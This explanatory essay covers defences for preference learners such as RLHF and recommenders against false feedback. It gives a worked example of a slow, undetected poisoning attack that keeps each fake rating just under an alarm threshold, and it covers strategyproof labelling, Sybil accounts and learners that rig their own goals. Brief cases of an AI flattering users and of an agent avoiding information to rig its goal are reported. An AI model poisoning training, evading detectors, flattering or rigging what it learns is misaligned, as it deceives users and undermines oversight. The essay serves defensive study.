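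When a company retrains a model, it can review the new version before releasing it to users. Like a rollback, this review leaves the update rule unchanged. A company that holds votes for a week before training on them has a week to remove fake ones, but it also learns about every real change a week late. A rollback discards what the model has learned from real votes since the restored version, unless the company can identify the fake votes and retrain on the rest.

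### What an attacker can do without raising an alarm

Review depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Engineers who protect power grids and factories have studied this problem in detail. Their systems often use a Kalman filter, which predicts each sensor reading and corrects its estimate by part of the difference between the prediction and the reading. A detector raises an alarm if these differences grow too large. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker who controls some of the sensors can destabilise such a system without triggering the alarm.

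Mo and Sinopoli's later paper, *Integrity attacks on cyber-physical systems* (2012), calculates an outer bound on the reachable set, meaning all the states and estimation errors that an undetected attacker can produce. It also proves a necessary condition for this set to be unbounded. If the set is bounded, the designer knows the worst an attacker can do undetected; otherwise, a patient attacker can push the estimate as far as they like.

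In the song-rating example, a patient attacker can move the estimate a long way without being detected. Suppose the attacker supplies all the ratings, η is 0.1, and the service raises an alarm whenever a rating differs from its current estimate by more than 0.5 stars. If the estimate is 3 stars, a rating of 5 triggers the alarm. But if each fake rating is exactly 0.5 above the current estimate, the estimate rises by 0.05 each time and reaches 4.5 after 30 ratings. No alarm is raised, because the detector compares each rating with an estimate that the attacker has already moved. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) analyses an attack of this kind, in which the adversary introduces a constant bias without triggering the detector. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) notes that undetected attacks often can't do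 great damage quickly and instead work over the long term.

A detector that adds up small deviations over time, or compares the estimate with last year's, would catch the slow attack, but it would also raise an alarm when listeners' tastes really had changed by the same amount. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that some attacks are too small for any detector to catch, and therefore designs the detector to minimise the damage from undetected attacks rather than maximise the number it catches.

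Alarm thresholds are also harder to set for preference learners, because honest people disagree far more than working sensors do. If honest ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 star, a threshold of 0.5 stars would flag about 62% of them. A threshold of 2 stars would flag only about 5%, but while the estimate is at 3, it would allow every rating from 1 to 5 and so wouldn't restrict the attacker at all. Detectors for preference data therefore have to use patterns across many ratings or accounts.

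Tests of such detectors on preference learners have covered particular attacks and particular checks. Li and colleagues' fake film raters escaped a statistical test once they imitated real rating patterns, which made them slightly less effective. TikTok's release check caught a drift towards longer search queries, while OpenAI's checks missed the flattery in GPT-4o. None of this work calculates everything an undetected attacker could reach, as Mo and Sinopoli do for linear systems with a known model and well-behaved noise. Their guarantees do not extend to preference learners, although the same question applies directly.

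### Feedback that people have no reason to falsify

Some false feedback comes from real users who exaggerate to get their way. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from several people's comparisons lack this property.

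In their example, a model must choose between answers a and b. Answer a is worth ½ to each of two labellers, the people who compare answers. Answer b is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. If both labellers are honest, a wins by 1 to ¾. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike the feature of a that the second enjoys. This lowers the first labeller's reported value for a from ½ to 0 and leaves their value for b at ¾, so b wins by ¾ to ½. The first labeller gains ¼ and the second loses ½. In the worst case, one labeller who exaggerates can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

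A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by lying. With k labellers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, even with unlimited data. For 100 labellers, that is 1%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. Following one labeller fails when everyone else disagrees with that labeller, and choosing between two options fails when both are bad for everyone. The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is a random version, in which the system picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, but an attacker with 5% of the accounts would have a 5% chance of deciding everything.

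Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that the model can produce any combination of features within a box, so that it can satisfy a wish about one feature without giving way on another. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median of each feature's weight. It then allows for estimation error by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates. The most that a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeller. If everyone is honest, the loss in average benefit is at most of the order of

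√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term shrinks as labellers are added, but the second grows unless each labeller supplies far more comparisons. With 30 features and 1,000 labellers, and ignoring constants, the first term is about 0.17. Bringing the second down to 0.1 would take 3 billion comparisons from each labeller. The guarantee is an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee alone is not reassuring with realistic amounts of data. It also applies only to rewards that are linear in known features.

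Payments can also encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts an auction rule that charges people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. The learner's estimation error then limits how much anyone can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

None of these methods stops an attacker who opens more accounts. Someone who wants a song at the top of the ranking can truthfully say so from 50 accounts, and a median will count all 50. Strategyproofness removes the reward for exaggerating but not for opening extra accounts, so a service also needs identity checks.

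### Does an uninfluenceable learner resist false data?

The learner itself may also have a reason to bias what it learns, like the child who chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that address this. A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, which goal it learns. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. If the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already fixed, so the process is uninfluenceable.

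Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

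Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what the agent *would have* learned under a fixed default behaviour. In a small grid world, the default was to walk to the mother and ask her, so the correct goal was whatever she would say. They tested a case where both parents would say "doctor". An ordinary agent avoided asking, left its goal undecided and went for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 under its own goal but −0.1 under the correct one. The agent with the counterfactual goal went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

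This protection doesn't cover false data from outside, because both definitions concern only the effect of the agent's own actions. If somebody bribes the mother to say "banker", her answer is still a fact about the world that the agent can't change, so the process remains uninfluenceable and the agent learns the wrong goal. Similarly, even if the music service's choice of songs had no effect on the picks it received, an attacker with 5% of the picks could still shift the estimate exactly as before. The counterfactual version may even make an attack simpler, because everything in the grid world depends on one person's answer.

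Making a service uninfluenceable does remove its incentive to help the attacker. A service that could choose whose feedback to collect, and earned more from listeners who were easy to please, would otherwise have a reason to seek out fake accounts that claimed to love whatever was cheapest to play. Like uninfluenceability, Carroll and colleagues' penalties on induced preference shifts restrain only the recommender, not the people who send it data.

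The property also conflicts with some other defences. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the people who make the changes. Review, rollback and the removal of fake votes all require such changes. Designers who wanted an uninfluenceable learner would have to specify in advance whose answers count and what counts as an answer, and an attacker who found a mistake in that specification could keep exploiting it.
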